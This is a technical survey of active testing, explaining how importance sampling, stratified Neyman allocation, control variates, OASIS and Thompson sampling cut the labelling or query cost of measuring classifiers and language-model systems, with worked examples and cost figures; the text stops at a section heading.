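# Choosing test inputs actively to measure black-box classifiers and language model systems

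## What is estimated, what it costs, and the statistics the methods share

Active testing is a family of statistical methods for measuring how well a machine learning system performs when checking it on every available test input would cost too much. The ordinary approach is to score the system on a random sample of inputs and report the average. An active method picks its inputs deliberately, usually one at a time using the results so far, and then corrects the average for how it picked them. If this works, the evaluator gets the same precision for less money.

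*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) gave the approach its name, but survey statisticians have worked on the same problem since at least the 1930s. They know a little about everyone in a population and must pay for each interview. Here the population is a set of test inputs, and the system under test may be an image classifier, a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) or an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools). The methods treat the system as a black box, which means that the evaluator sees only its inputs and outputs.

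### The task

The *target system* stays fixed while the evaluator measures it. The evaluator holds a *pool* of N test inputs and wants one number about the system's performance on them. Take accuracy, the simplest such number. Let zᵢ be 1 if the system handles input i correctly and 0 if it does not. The pool accuracy is then

θ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N.

Other aggregates include the average loss, the F-measure (which combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it catches) and the gap in error rates between two groups of people. Estimating them takes extra algebra, but the problem is basically the same.

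The evaluator can obtain only n of the N scores, a limit called the *budget*. The evaluator must therefore choose a *selection rule*, which determines which inputs to score, and an *estimator*, which turns the observed scores into an estimate of θ. The baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat is *uniform sampling*, which gives every input the same chance of being scored and estimates θ by the plain average of the observed scores.

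Active testing is easily confused with active learning, in which a developer chooses training examples to improve a model. According to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024), a good rule for evaluation selects inputs where the model's performance is most uncertain, whereas a good rule for training selects the examples that should improve the model most.

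### Labels, queries and runs

Papers on the subject use "cost" and "budget" to mean quite different things. Often the scarce item is the *label*, the reference answer or verdict that the evaluator needs to score one output, because grading an output costs much more than calling the system. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), whose prompts include requests for counselling, about 46,755 calls to commercial models cost $500, while the human evaluation took 218 hours and cost $10,528. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent about 242 hours grading machine-written work. Their time was worth an estimated $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. Expert time can cost even more in medicine, where *Metric Match* (2026) puts an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour.

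In other evaluations, the correct answers are already recorded, or a test program checks the output at almost no cost, and the expensive step is the *query*, which sends one input to the target system. Agents have made this common. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, costs $715 to $935 for three frontier models. A single evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The price also depends heavily on the system tested. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks language models, found that the cost per task among ten leading models ranged from $0.96 to $13.04.

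Randomness also raises the cost of testing, because a language model may answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A single *run*, one randomly generated output, gives only a noisy measurement of how the system handles that prompt, so the budget must cover repeats. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that doing eight runs instead of each one would cost about $320,000.

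Confusing the cost of querying the model with the cost of labeling can make a saving look real when it is not. Fogliato and colleagues choose which images to label using a classifier's confidence on every image in the pool. When that classifier is the target itself, the evaluator makes N queries before buying the first label. Those queries hardly matter for an image classifier, but for an agent at $10 a task they would be the entire bill, and the method would save nothing worth having. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) also distinguishes its own method, which cuts the number of calls to the model, from earlier work that cuts the cost of rating the model's outputs.

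Whether queries or labels cost more can vary even within one benchmark. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate published machine learning papers, and a *judge*, a language model that scores another system's output, grades the result. According to Hugging Face, one agent's attempt at one paper costs $400, and grading it costs $66 with a small judge model or about $830 with a stronger one. Upgrading the judge therefore makes the labels cost more than the queries.

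Evaluators can also save computation by shortening runs. Shi and colleagues stop an agent partway through a task once its eventual success or failure has become predictable, which removes 13% to 26% of the agent's steps on three benchmarks. Evaluators can combine this with choosing inputs actively.

### How far off a random sample is

Suppose each unit of budget buys one score. If the pool accuracy is p, a randomly drawn score has *variance* p(1 − p). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the typical error of the average, its *standard error*, is

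√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.9, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 labels, 1.5 for 400 and 0.3 for 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, which is the economic case for active testing. Real tests are often small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists question sets in current use of 40 to 3,000 questions. At an accuracy of 0.5, with one run per question, the formula gives a standard error of 7.9 percentage points for the smallest set and 0.9 for the largest.

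When n is a sizeable part of N, the true error is smaller, because the evaluator has labels for much of the pool. The variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N, the finite-pool correction, and reaches zero when every input has a label. The numbers that follow omit this correction, as if the pool were very large.

We can use one example for all the methods. Suppose 80% of the pool is easy inputs, which the system gets right 99% of the time, and 20% is hard inputs, which it gets right half the time. The true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.892. Estimating it by labeling 100 uniformly sampled inputs gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

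A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here is 6.1 points each way. By Wu and colleagues' definition, if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, drawing new inputs each time, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true pool accuracy. The evaluator would need about 3,700 labels to narrow this interval to one point each way.

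### What goes wrong if one simply tests the hard inputs

Labeling 100 random inputs reveals 10.8 errors on average, 10 of them in the hard group. About 80 of the labels go to easy inputs and together reveal less than one error on average. An obvious response is to move those labels to the hard group.

Suppose the evaluator labels 50 easy and 50 hard inputs and takes the plain average. The expected accuracy is (0.99 + 0.50)/2 = 0.745, an error rate of 25.5%, while the true rate is 10.8%. The estimated error rate is therefore 14.7 points too high on average, and this systematic error is its *bias*. The random part of the error is 3.6 points. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. Labelling more inputs in the same proportions shrinks the random part towards zero but doesn't reduce the bias.

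Kossen and colleagues warn that labelling the points where a model is least certain will tend to overstate its loss, since those points are harder than average. They add that the distortion is stronger for overconfident models, so it can skew comparisons between models as well as each model's score.

CritPt v2, a benchmark from October 2026, shows how large the effect can be. It has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 of them, having dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on the hard 40. If it also solves the other 30, its accuracy on the full set is 84%, which is 12 points higher. Artificial Analysis correctly labels the 72% as a score on a hard subset, but a reader could mistake it for accuracy on the full benchmark.

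### Importance weights

The bias has a simple cure, provided that the evaluator chooses inputs at random with known probabilities. Let qᵢ be the probability that a given draw picks input i, and suppose that draws are independent, so that an input can come up twice. Instead of averaging the scores zᵢ, average the quantities

zᵢ / (N qᵢ).

The factor 1/(N qᵢ) is the *importance weight*. A single draw selects input i with probability qᵢ and then contributes zᵢ/(N qᵢ), so the expected contribution from input i is zᵢ/N. Summing over the pool gives θ. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of probabilities, as long as qᵢ is above zero wherever zᵢ is nonzero. This rules out labelling only the hard inputs, because weighting cannot correct for inputs that are never selected.

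Suppose each draw in the example comes from the hard group with probability one half. Hard inputs are then 2.5 times as common in the sample as in the pool, so they get weight 0.4, and easy inputs get weight 1.6. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.99 = 0.892, which equals the pool average.

Although this estimate of accuracy is unbiased, its standard error with 100 draws is 7.2 points, more than twice that of uniform sampling. It is this large because the number of easy draws fluctuates around 50, and each easy draw nearly always adds a success with weight 1.6. If the evaluator instead weights the errors, estimates the error rate and subtracts it from one, the standard error drops to 2.0 points with the same labels. Easy inputs rarely produce an error, so the number of them drawn has little effect on this estimate.

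Under the same formula, the best possible probabilities are proportional to the losses, so qᵢ = Lᵢ/(L₁ + … + L_N), where Lᵢ is the loss on input i. Every weighted term Lᵢ/(N qᵢ) then equals the average loss, and a single draw gives the answer with no variance. Nobody can use these probabilities, because computing the losses requires the labels. Practical methods instead use estimates from a *surrogate*, a cheaper model that predicts labels, outputs or losses before the evaluator obtains them. Kossen and colleagues use a surrogate together with LURE, a version of the weights suited to drawing without replacement.

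The main danger comes from inputs that the surrogate wrongly rates as unlikely to produce errors. Suppose the selection rule gives such an input one tenth of its uniform probability. Its weight is then 10, and if it appears in a sample of 100 and turns out to be an error, it alone raises the estimated error rate by 10 percentage points. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted per-input weights to language models that generate whole answers. The method did no better than uniform sampling, even with a better measure of uncertainty. They attribute this to systematic differences between which inputs were hard for the surrogate and which were hard for the target, which the weights magnified.

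### Stratification and Neyman allocation

Importance weighting leaves the number of draws from each group to chance. *Stratification* fixes it. The evaluator divides the pool into groups, or strata, decides how many labels each will get, samples uniformly within each group, and averages the group accuracies in proportion to group size. This is unbiased for any division and any split of the labels that leaves no group empty. Write Wₕ for group h's share of the pool, Sₕ for the standard deviation of scores within it and nₕ for the number of labels it receives. The variance of the estimate is the sum over groups of

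Wₕ² Sₕ² / nₕ.

Only variation within groups appears here. In the example, the difference between easy and hard inputs accounts for 40% of the variance under uniform sampling. Fixing the split at 80 and 20, which is called proportional allocation, removes that part of the variance and lowers the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.4.

We can do better by shifting labels towards the group with more left to learn. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) explain why in *TS-Neyman* by considering one label at a time. If a group already has nₕ labels, one more lowers the variance by Wₕ²Sₕ²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)], where Wₕ is the group's size and Sₕ is its standard deviation. Giving each new label to the group where this reduction is largest yields the best split for any total number of labels. The reductions become about equal across groups, which happens when nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ. Statisticians call this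 split *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper.

The hard group has S = √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50, and the easy group has S = √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.10. Multiplying each S by the group's share of the pool gives 0.100 for the hard group and 0.080 for the easy group, so the hard group receives 56 of the 100 labels although it is only a fifth of the pool.

| Split of 100 labels | Easy | Hard | Standard error | Effective sample size |
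|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 80 | about 20 | 3.1 points | 100 |
| Proportional | 80 | 20 | 2.4 points | 166 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 1.8 points | 295 |
| Neyman | 44 | 56 | 1.8 points | 299 |
| Hard group neglected | 95 | 5 | 4.5 points | 47 |

The *effective sample size* in the last column is the number of uniformly sampled inputs that would give the same variance. With Neyman allocation, 100 labels are equivalent to 299 uniformly sampled ones. The equal split does almost as well, and giving hard inputs anywhere from 12 to 92 of the labels beats uniform sampling here. An evaluator who knows roughly where the errors are will get most of the gain, but one who has it backwards, as in the bottom row, will get the same variance as uniform sampling with half as many labels.

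If labels cost more in some groups than in others, Morikawa and colleagues' rule is to divide each group's share of the labels by the square root of its cost per label. If hard inputs cost four times as much to grade, their share would fall from 56% to 39%.

All this assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviations, which depend on labels not yet collected. One option is to predict them. Fogliato and colleagues formed ten groups of images according to a model's predicted chance of being right, and estimated the accuracy of CLIP, an image classifier, on a range of recognition tasks. Compared with uniform sampling, the mean squared error fell about tenfold on some tasks but did not fall at all on others, because the predictions for correct and incorrect answers largely overlapped there. Proportional allocation was never worse than uniform sampling, in theory or in their experiments,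 but Neyman allocation sometimes was when the predicted standard deviations were poor. On one dataset, Neyman allocation took too few samples from a group that the model was confident about but that actually varied a good deal. They recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only with well-calibrated predictions, meaning that inputs with a predicted 90% chance of success do succeed about 90% of the time.

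The other answer is to estimate the standard deviations as labels come in, which makes the method fully active. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose the evaluator starts with five labels from each group. One time in sixteen, all five hard inputs will come out the same, all right or all wrong. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a rule that relies on it will never sample that group again, even though the group holds most of the errors. The final accuracy estimate would be 10 points off. Morikawa and colleagues prevent this by treating each group's variance as uncertain. At every step they draw a plausible value for it at random, from a distribution that is wide while labels are few, and use that value to choose the next group, so a group whose first labels all agree can still be sampled again. In a replay on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this came within about 8%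 of the best possible allocation, whereas rules that relied on the early estimates could end up more than ten times worse.

### Control variates

A surrogate's predictions can also improve the estimate without any influence on which inputs the evaluator selects. Let ẑᵢ be the predicted score on input i, available for the whole pool. Averaging the predictions costs nothing, but the result is only as good as the surrogate. So the evaluator labels a uniform sample, computes the prediction error zᵢ − ẑᵢ on each labelled input, and adds the average of these errors:

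estimate = (average of ẑᵢ over the pool) + (average of zᵢ − ẑᵢ over the sample).

The expected value of the second term is the surrogate's average error over the whole pool, and adding it back gives θ exactly. Statisticians call the prediction a *control variate*. Fogliato and colleagues call the estimator by its name in survey research, the difference estimator. Its variance depends on how much the prediction errors vary, rather than the scores themselves. A good surrogate makes small errors, which keeps the variance small. A bad one makes the estimate less precise but cannot introduce bias, provided that the predictions do not use the sampled labels.

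If the surrogate predicts 0.99 for every easy input and 0.50 for every hard one, the standard error with 100 uniformly sampled labels is 2.4 points. Proportional stratification gives the same standard error because both methods remove the difference between the groups and leave the variation within them. In experiments by Fogliato and colleagues, the two methods also gave similar gains when predictions were calibrated, and using both together added almost nothing. If the surrogate's predictions are swapped, with 0.50 for easy inputs and 0.99 for hard ones, the estimate still centres on 0.892, but its standard error is 4.6 points, about 50% larger than with no surrogate.

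The control variate helps more when the surrogate's predictions contain information that the groups do not. Suppose half the hard inputs have a 90% chance of success and the other half 10%, and the predictions distinguish the two halves. The standard deviation of the prediction errors within the hard group then falls from 0.50 to 0.30. With Neyman allocation based on these errors, the overall standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.4 points, and 100 labels give about the same precision as nearly 500 uniformly sampled ones. Replacing the plain average of the prediction errors with an average of (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)/(N qᵢ) gives an importance-weighted version, which both corrects for unequal selection and uses the predictions. Wu and colleagues build their method on this form.

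### This pool, or all future inputs

The accuracy θ describes only the N inputs in the pool, but readers of the result often want to know how the system will do on inputs that nobody has collected yet. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

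The pool is then a sample with its own error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which no selection rule can reduce. In the 80/20 example, a pool of 10,000 inputs adds an error of 0.3 points, which is small next to the 1.8 points from Neyman allocation. But GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Liu and colleagues use as a pool, has only 198 inputs. At the same accuracy, an evaluator who labelled all of them would know the benchmark accuracy exactly, but their estimate of the generalized accuracy would still have an error of 2.2 points. Active testing is useful when the pool is large and the budget is small. When the pool is small and the goal is to estimate accuracy on future inputs, the money is better spent on writing more questions.

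Even that figure depends on the pool being a random sample of future inputs, and benchmark designers seldom build it that way. Wu and colleagues note that curated question sets often include adversarial and edge cases and may not represent what users will ask. They therefore guarantee coverage only for accuracy on the pool, which requires no assumption about where the questions came from. Kossen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues likewise design their estimators so that the average estimate equals the result of labelling the whole pool.

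The choice between measuring benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change the conclusion of a model comparison. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, covers tests of 22 language models and notes that some pairs differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In these pairs, one model did better on the benchmark questions, but the evidence does not settle whether it would do better on another set.

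## Importance sampling for error rates and F-measures

A hospital that buys a diagnosis system usually gets the classifier without the patient records used to train it. Any error rate the supplier quotes describes the supplier's patients, so the hospital has to pay for new labels to learn the rate among its own. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, worked out how to choose the cases to label so that a fixed number of labels gives the most accurate estimate. They use importance sampling, with selection probabilities computed from the classifier's confidence.

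### The best selection probabilities

The evaluator draws n inputs with replacement and weights their losses as in the previous section. But Sawade and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights instead of by nN:

R̂ = (L₁/q₁ + … + Lₙ/qₙ) / (1/q₁ + … + 1/qₙ).

Here Lₜ is the loss on the t-th draw (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), qₜ is the probability of drawing that input, and R̂ estimates the pool's error rate R. This kind of estimator is called *self-normalised*. Its value always lies between 0 and 1, and its precision is the same whether the evaluator counts errors or successes. In the 80/20 example, with half the draws from the hard group, its standard error is 2.4 points in both cases. The earlier estimator's standard error is 7.2 points when counting successes and 2.0 when counting errors. The self-normalised estimator is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two averages. But its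 squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and its variance only to 1/n, so in large samples nearly all of its mean squared error is variance.

To find the best probabilities, subtract R from the estimate:

R̂ − R = [(L₁ − R)/q₁ + … + (Lₙ − R)/qₙ] / (1/q₁ + … + 1/qₙ).

For large n the denominator is close to nN. The error is then roughly an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its variance is 1/n times the sum over the pool of

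Dᵢ² / (N² qᵢ),

where Dᵢ² is the expected squared gap between the loss on input i and the overall rate R. By the same argument as for Neyman allocation, with single inputs in place of groups, this sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to Dᵢ. If the inputs come from a general distribution p(x) rather than a finite pool, the rule becomes

q*(x) ∝ p(x) √E[(L − R)² | x].

For error rates, an input with error probability e has a gap of 1 − R with probability e and a gap of R otherwise, so D² = (1 − 2R)e + R². With an overall error rate R of 0.1, this gives the following values.

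| Chance of an error | Expected squared gap | Relative selection probability | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |

The last row shows that inputs sure to be misclassified should be drawn often, even though their labels add no information. Independent draws leave the number of these inputs in the sample to chance. If they are drawn rarely, each carries a large weight, and the estimate changes a lot depending on whether the sample has none, one or two of them. Drawing them often, with small weights, makes their total contribution steadier. Stratification fixes the number drawn from each group, so Neyman allocation can give a group of sure errors almost no labels.

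This extra randomness increases the standard error. In the 80/20 example, the optimal rule takes 53% of the draws from the hard group and reaches a standard error of 2.4 points with 100 labels. Uniform sampling would need about 169 labels to be that precise. With the same information, Neyman allocation made 100 labels as precise as 299 uniformly sampled ones.

### Using the classifier's own confidence

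The evaluator knows neither e nor R, so Sawade and colleagues estimate both from the classifier's predicted probabilities. If the classifier gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.93, they set e to 0.07, and they set R to the average e over the pool. A two-class classifier always picks the class with the higher predicted probability, so this estimate of e never exceeds 0.5, and the third row of the table never arises. The rule then favours inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier gives both classes similar probabilities. If the average e is 0.5, the rule reduces to uniform sampling.

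They tested this on 84,330 emails from a mail provider, training a spam filter on messages up to February 2008 and estimating its error rate on later ones. They also trained classifiers on one collection of handwritten digits to tell 4s from 9s and tested them on another collection. The true error rates were between 2% and 3%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the active estimates were more accurate in all three tests. For spam, 70 actively chosen labels gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 labels chosen uniformly at random.

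The gain was smaller in a second experiment, where an active learner had chosen the training examples. With 100 test labels, active sampling reduced the average error of the estimate from 1.7 to 1.4 points for email and from 1.2 to 0.8 for one of the digit sets. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, uniform sampling would need roughly 160 to 210 labels to match this accuracy across the three datasets.

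Sawade and colleagues also derived confidence intervals. For spam, these were narrower than the intervals from uniform sampling and their coverage was closer to the nominal 95%, but both kinds contained the true value less than 95% of the time. This is because small samples often contain no errors, which makes the estimated variance zero and shrinks the interval to a point. At the spam filter's error rate of 2.45%, this happens in 18% of uniform samples of 70.

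All of this depends on how well the classifier's confidence indicates where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier is certain about 98% of the pool and gives its prediction a probability of 0.5 on the other 2%. Those probabilities imply that R is 0.01, so the rule draws each uncertain input 70 times as often as each certain one. If the certain predictions are all correct, 100 labels chosen this way estimate R as precisely as about 1,750 chosen uniformly. If 5% of the certain predictions are wrong, the same 100 labels are only as precise as 50 uniform ones. Overconfidence hides the errors and also lowers the classifier's estimate of R, which sets the minimum chance of selection for inputs it is certain about.

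Sawade and colleagues saw this with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every word or pixel as independent evidence and so produces extreme probabilities. Their rule seldom picked the inputs that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and uniform sampling did better. With logistic regression, active sampling did better than uniform sampling once the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct labels reached 0.6, which took only eight training examples.

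Even if the confidences are badly wrong, the estimate still converges to the true value as labels accumulate, provided that every input has some chance of selection. For small samples, Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, suggests either setting a lower limit on the assumed R or replacing it with the running estimate as labels come in.

### Ratios and rare positives

When positives are rare, an error rate says little. If one input in 1,000 is positive, a classifier that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Evaluators therefore use the F-measure or one of its two ingredients, *precision* (the share of alarms that are right) and *recall* (the share of positives that the classifier catches):

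F = TP / [α(TP + FP) + (1 − α)(TP + FN)].

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula gives precision when α is 1, recall when α is 0, and the usual balanced F-measure when α is ½. True negatives do not appear in it, so labeling them does little to improve the estimate.

When one input in a thousand is positive, a uniform sample of 1,000 inputs contains one positive on average. It contains none 37% of the time, which leaves recall undefined. Estimating a recall of 0.8 with a standard error of 5 percentage points requires about 64 positives, or about 64,000 labels.

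Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, extended the earlier method to this case. An F-measure is a ratio of two sums over the pool, and a self-normalised estimator is already a ratio, so the same derivation goes through. Let p be the probability that an input is truly positive. The best selection probabilities are proportional to

- √[(1 − F)² p + α²F²(1 − p)] for inputs that the classifier calls positive,
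- (1 − α) F √p for inputs that it calls negative.

For precision the second line is zero, so the evaluator labels only inputs that the classifier marked positive. Estimating recall also requires labels for inputs it marked negative, because any positives it missed are among these. As before, the evaluator takes p and a first guess at F from the classifier. Sawade's experiments included 7,285 Reuters news articles on ten topics, some much rarer than others. The advantage over uniform sampling was greatest when the classes were most unequal in size.

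The advantage of importance sampling over uniform sampling can be large, but it is fragile. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 inputs are positive. The classifier flags 100 inputs and is right about 80 of them. The 20 positives it misses are all among 400 borderline inputs, each with probability p = 0.05 of being positive, and the other 99,500 inputs are certainly negative. F is then 0.8. Estimating it with a standard error of 5 points takes about 38,400 labels with uniform sampling, but only about 150 with the optimal sampling probabilities.

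If 20 more positives are hidden among the 99,500 inputs, the true F drops to 0.73. An evaluator who still believes that p is zero there will never sample those inputs, and the estimate will settle at 0.80 however many labels are used. An evaluator who knows that the 20 positives are there, but not which inputs they are, should use 89% of the labels to look for them and will need about 10,900 labels. Uniform sampling would need 45,900, so the reduction is now fourfold instead of 250-fold. Large reductions in labeling for rare positives therefore require scores that place nearly all the positives, including the missed ones, in a small part of the pool.

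### OASIS: learning the probabilities from the labels

Matching records between databases is an extreme case of this problem. Two lists of n products, with no duplicates in either, form n² pairs, and at most n of these are true matches. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents a sampler for this task. Record-matching systems give each pair a similarity score, but often the score is not a probability, so a sampler that treats it as one may sample the wrong pairs. OASIS starts from the scores and corrects them as labels arrive.

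The evaluator first divides the pairs by score into strata, usually 30 to 60. Most pairs fall into a few huge low-scoring strata, and the likely matches fall into tiny high-scoring ones. For each stratum, OASIS keeps a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion, over the share of pairs that match. This distribution starts near the stratum's average score. At each step, OASIS puts its current estimates of the match rates and F into the optimal formula, which gives every stratum a selection probability. It draws a stratum, then draws a pair uniformly within it and obtains its label. It uses the label to update the stratum's match rate and the estimate of F.

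OASIS mixes a small share ε of uniform sampling into the optimal probabilities to keep the estimate from getting stuck at a wrong value, as in the example with hidden positives. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimate then converges to the pool's true F-measure as the number of draws grows. They show that, although each draw depends on earlier labels, every weighted term still has the right expected value given the past, and that the uniform share keeps the weights at or below 1/ε. The numerator and denominator of F therefore both converge, and so does their ratio.

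The theorem gives no error bound for a particular budget, and the protection can take many draws to work. In the experiments ε was 0.001, so 5,000 draws include about five uniform ones. A match found in a stratum that OASIS reaches almost only through those draws would have a weight near 1,000. In practice, most of the protection has to come from the Beta distributions, which keep some probability on strata where no match has been found yet.

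Marchant and Rubinstein compared OASIS with uniform sampling, proportional stratification, and Sawade and colleagues' method, which uses fixed sampling probabilities. Their five record-matching datasets covered shop products, restaurants and academic citations, with between 48 and 3,381 non-matches for every match. They ran each method 1,000 times on pools of about 54,000 to 676,000 pairs. OASIS was the most accurate on four of the five datasets, and at an imbalance of about 3,000 to 1 it needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for the same accuracy. On the fifth, the citation dataset with the mildest imbalance, it was only competitive. On a sixth dataset, of tweets split evenly between two classes, all the methods performed about the same.

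Proportional stratification did little better than uniform sampling in these tests, although Fogliato and colleagues recommend it as the safe default for accuracy. It can't help much when positives are rare, because the strata that contain them are tiny and so get almost none of the labels.

Updating the selection probabilities helped most when the scores were poor. With raw scores from a support vector machine, which measure distance from the decision boundary, the fixed-probability method lost much of its accuracy compared with calibrated scores, while OASIS lost less. In one run on a pool of 53,753 product pairs, OASIS's estimated match rates settled after about 4,000 labels and its selection probabilities after about 8,500, so an evaluator with a few hundred labels is still relying mainly on the original scores.

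Marchant and Rubinstein drew the pools at random from larger datasets and expected the F-measure to be nearly the same on the pools as on the full datasets. But one pool contained only 20 matches, of which the classifier found 18. Even if every pair in that pool were labelled, the resulting estimate of recall on the full dataset would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

### Sampling with replacement from a small pool

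Kossen and colleagues later compared Active Risk Estimation with their own method, in which a separate surrogate model predicts the losses. They estimated the target model's mean squared error on a regression task with a pool of only 45 points. Active Risk Estimation beat uniform sampling but did clearly worse than their method.

One reason is that Sawade and colleagues draw with replacement. Drawing without replacement gives the exact answer once every point has a label, whereas the weighted average of repeated draws stays noisy. Active Risk Estimation made about 9.8 times as many draws as there were points in the pool. Even uniform draws would take about 4.4 times the pool size, on average, to reach all 45 points, and draws with unequal probabilities would take more. Sawade and colleagues had noted that an evaluator can look up a repeated label instead of requesting it again. Kossen and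 colleagues therefore also counted only new labels, but Active Risk Estimation still did far worse. Removing each point after its draw didn't work either, because the weights are correct only if every point stays available.

Self-normalising the weights also limits Active Risk Estimation in this setting. With a single draw, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that input's loss. Kossen and colleagues' estimator can give the exact answer from one label if the evaluator knows every loss in advance, but Active Risk Estimation cannot.

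The comparison probably overstates the gap for larger problems. Kossen and colleagues generated the data from a Gaussian process, a standard model of random smooth curves, and their surrogate was a Gaussian process with the same settings, so it had the right model from the start. They also expected the gap to narrow as pools grow, though their method was still clearly better with 295 points. Sawade and colleagues' larger digit pool had 13,782 images, and 200 uniform draws would include only one or two repeats. Active draws repeat more often because they concentrate on fewer images, but in pools of that size, relying on the target's own confidence is probably the bigger weakness.

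## Active Bayesian Assessment: groups of inputs as arms of a bandit

A hospital may need to know more than its classifier's error rate for the whole pool, such as which diagnosis the classifier gets wrong most often or whether it works as well for women as for men. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, treat these as questions about groups of inputs. They divide the pool by predicted class, by the classifier's confidence, or by an attribute such as gender. After each label, they choose which group to sample next and pick an input from it at random. The same research group later built a related method for language model systems.

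### A Beta distribution for each group

Like OASIS, the method uses Beta distributions. Here they represent what the evaluator knows about each group's accuracy. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a + b grows. Each correct prediction adds one to a and each error adds one to b, so after n labels and r correct predictions, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

The starting distribution, or *prior*, can be uninformative or informative. The uninformative prior is Beta(1, 1), under which every accuracy is equally likely. The informative prior is Beta(2s, 2(1 − s)), where s is the classifier's average confidence on the group's inputs. Computing s requires no labels, and the prior gives it as much weight as two labels.

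Suppose a classifier is 70% confident on average when it labels an image as a lizard. The informative prior is Beta(1.4, 0.6), with mean 0.70. If the first prediction checked is wrong, the distribution becomes Beta(1.4, 1.6) and the mean drops to 0.47. If the second is correct, it becomes Beta(2.4, 1.6), with mean 0.60. The labels soon outweigh the prior, which limits how much an overconfident classifier can distort the estimate.

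### Thompson sampling

To choose the next group, Ji and colleagues borrow from the *multi-armed bandit problem*. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. If the gambler always pulls the arm that looks best so far, they may never return to a good arm that paid badly at first. Trying all the arms equally wastes money on bad ones.

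*Thompson sampling*, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, draws a payout rate at random from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In an example by Russo and colleagues, one arm has paid out on 60% of 1,000 pulls and another on 40% of 1,000. A third arm, tried only a few times, has an expected rate of 40%. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It picks the third arm more often than the second because the third has been tried so little that it could still be the best, while the second almost certainly isn't.

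To find a classifier's least accurate group, the evaluator reverses the goal and labels an input from the group with the *lowest* draw. One step might look like this:

| Predicted class | Distribution | Mean accuracy | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Beta(2.4, 1.6) | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Woman | Beta(12, 10) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Oak | Beta(20, 2) | 0.91 | 0.93 |

"Lizard" has the lowest draw, so the evaluator labels a random image that the classifier called a lizard. If the prediction is wrong, the distribution becomes Beta(2.4, 2.6), with mean 0.48, and "lizard" now looks like the worst class. "Woman" had the lowest mean before this step, but "lizard" would still have had a lower draw than "woman" about 40% of the time, because four labels' worth of evidence leaves a lot of uncertainty. "Oak" would almost never have had the lowest draw. To find the m worst groups, Ji and colleagues label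 one input from each of the m groups with the lowest draws.

In the long run, Thompson sampling spends nearly all its measurements on the apparent best arm, so it needs a huge number of them to rule out the others. Russo's *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (2016) proposes a version that, on a fraction of steps, redraws until a different arm comes out on top and measures that arm instead. Ji and colleagues found that this made almost no difference, but they tested only whether the ranking was right, while Russo was concerned with how long it takes to be confident in it.

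### A reward for each task

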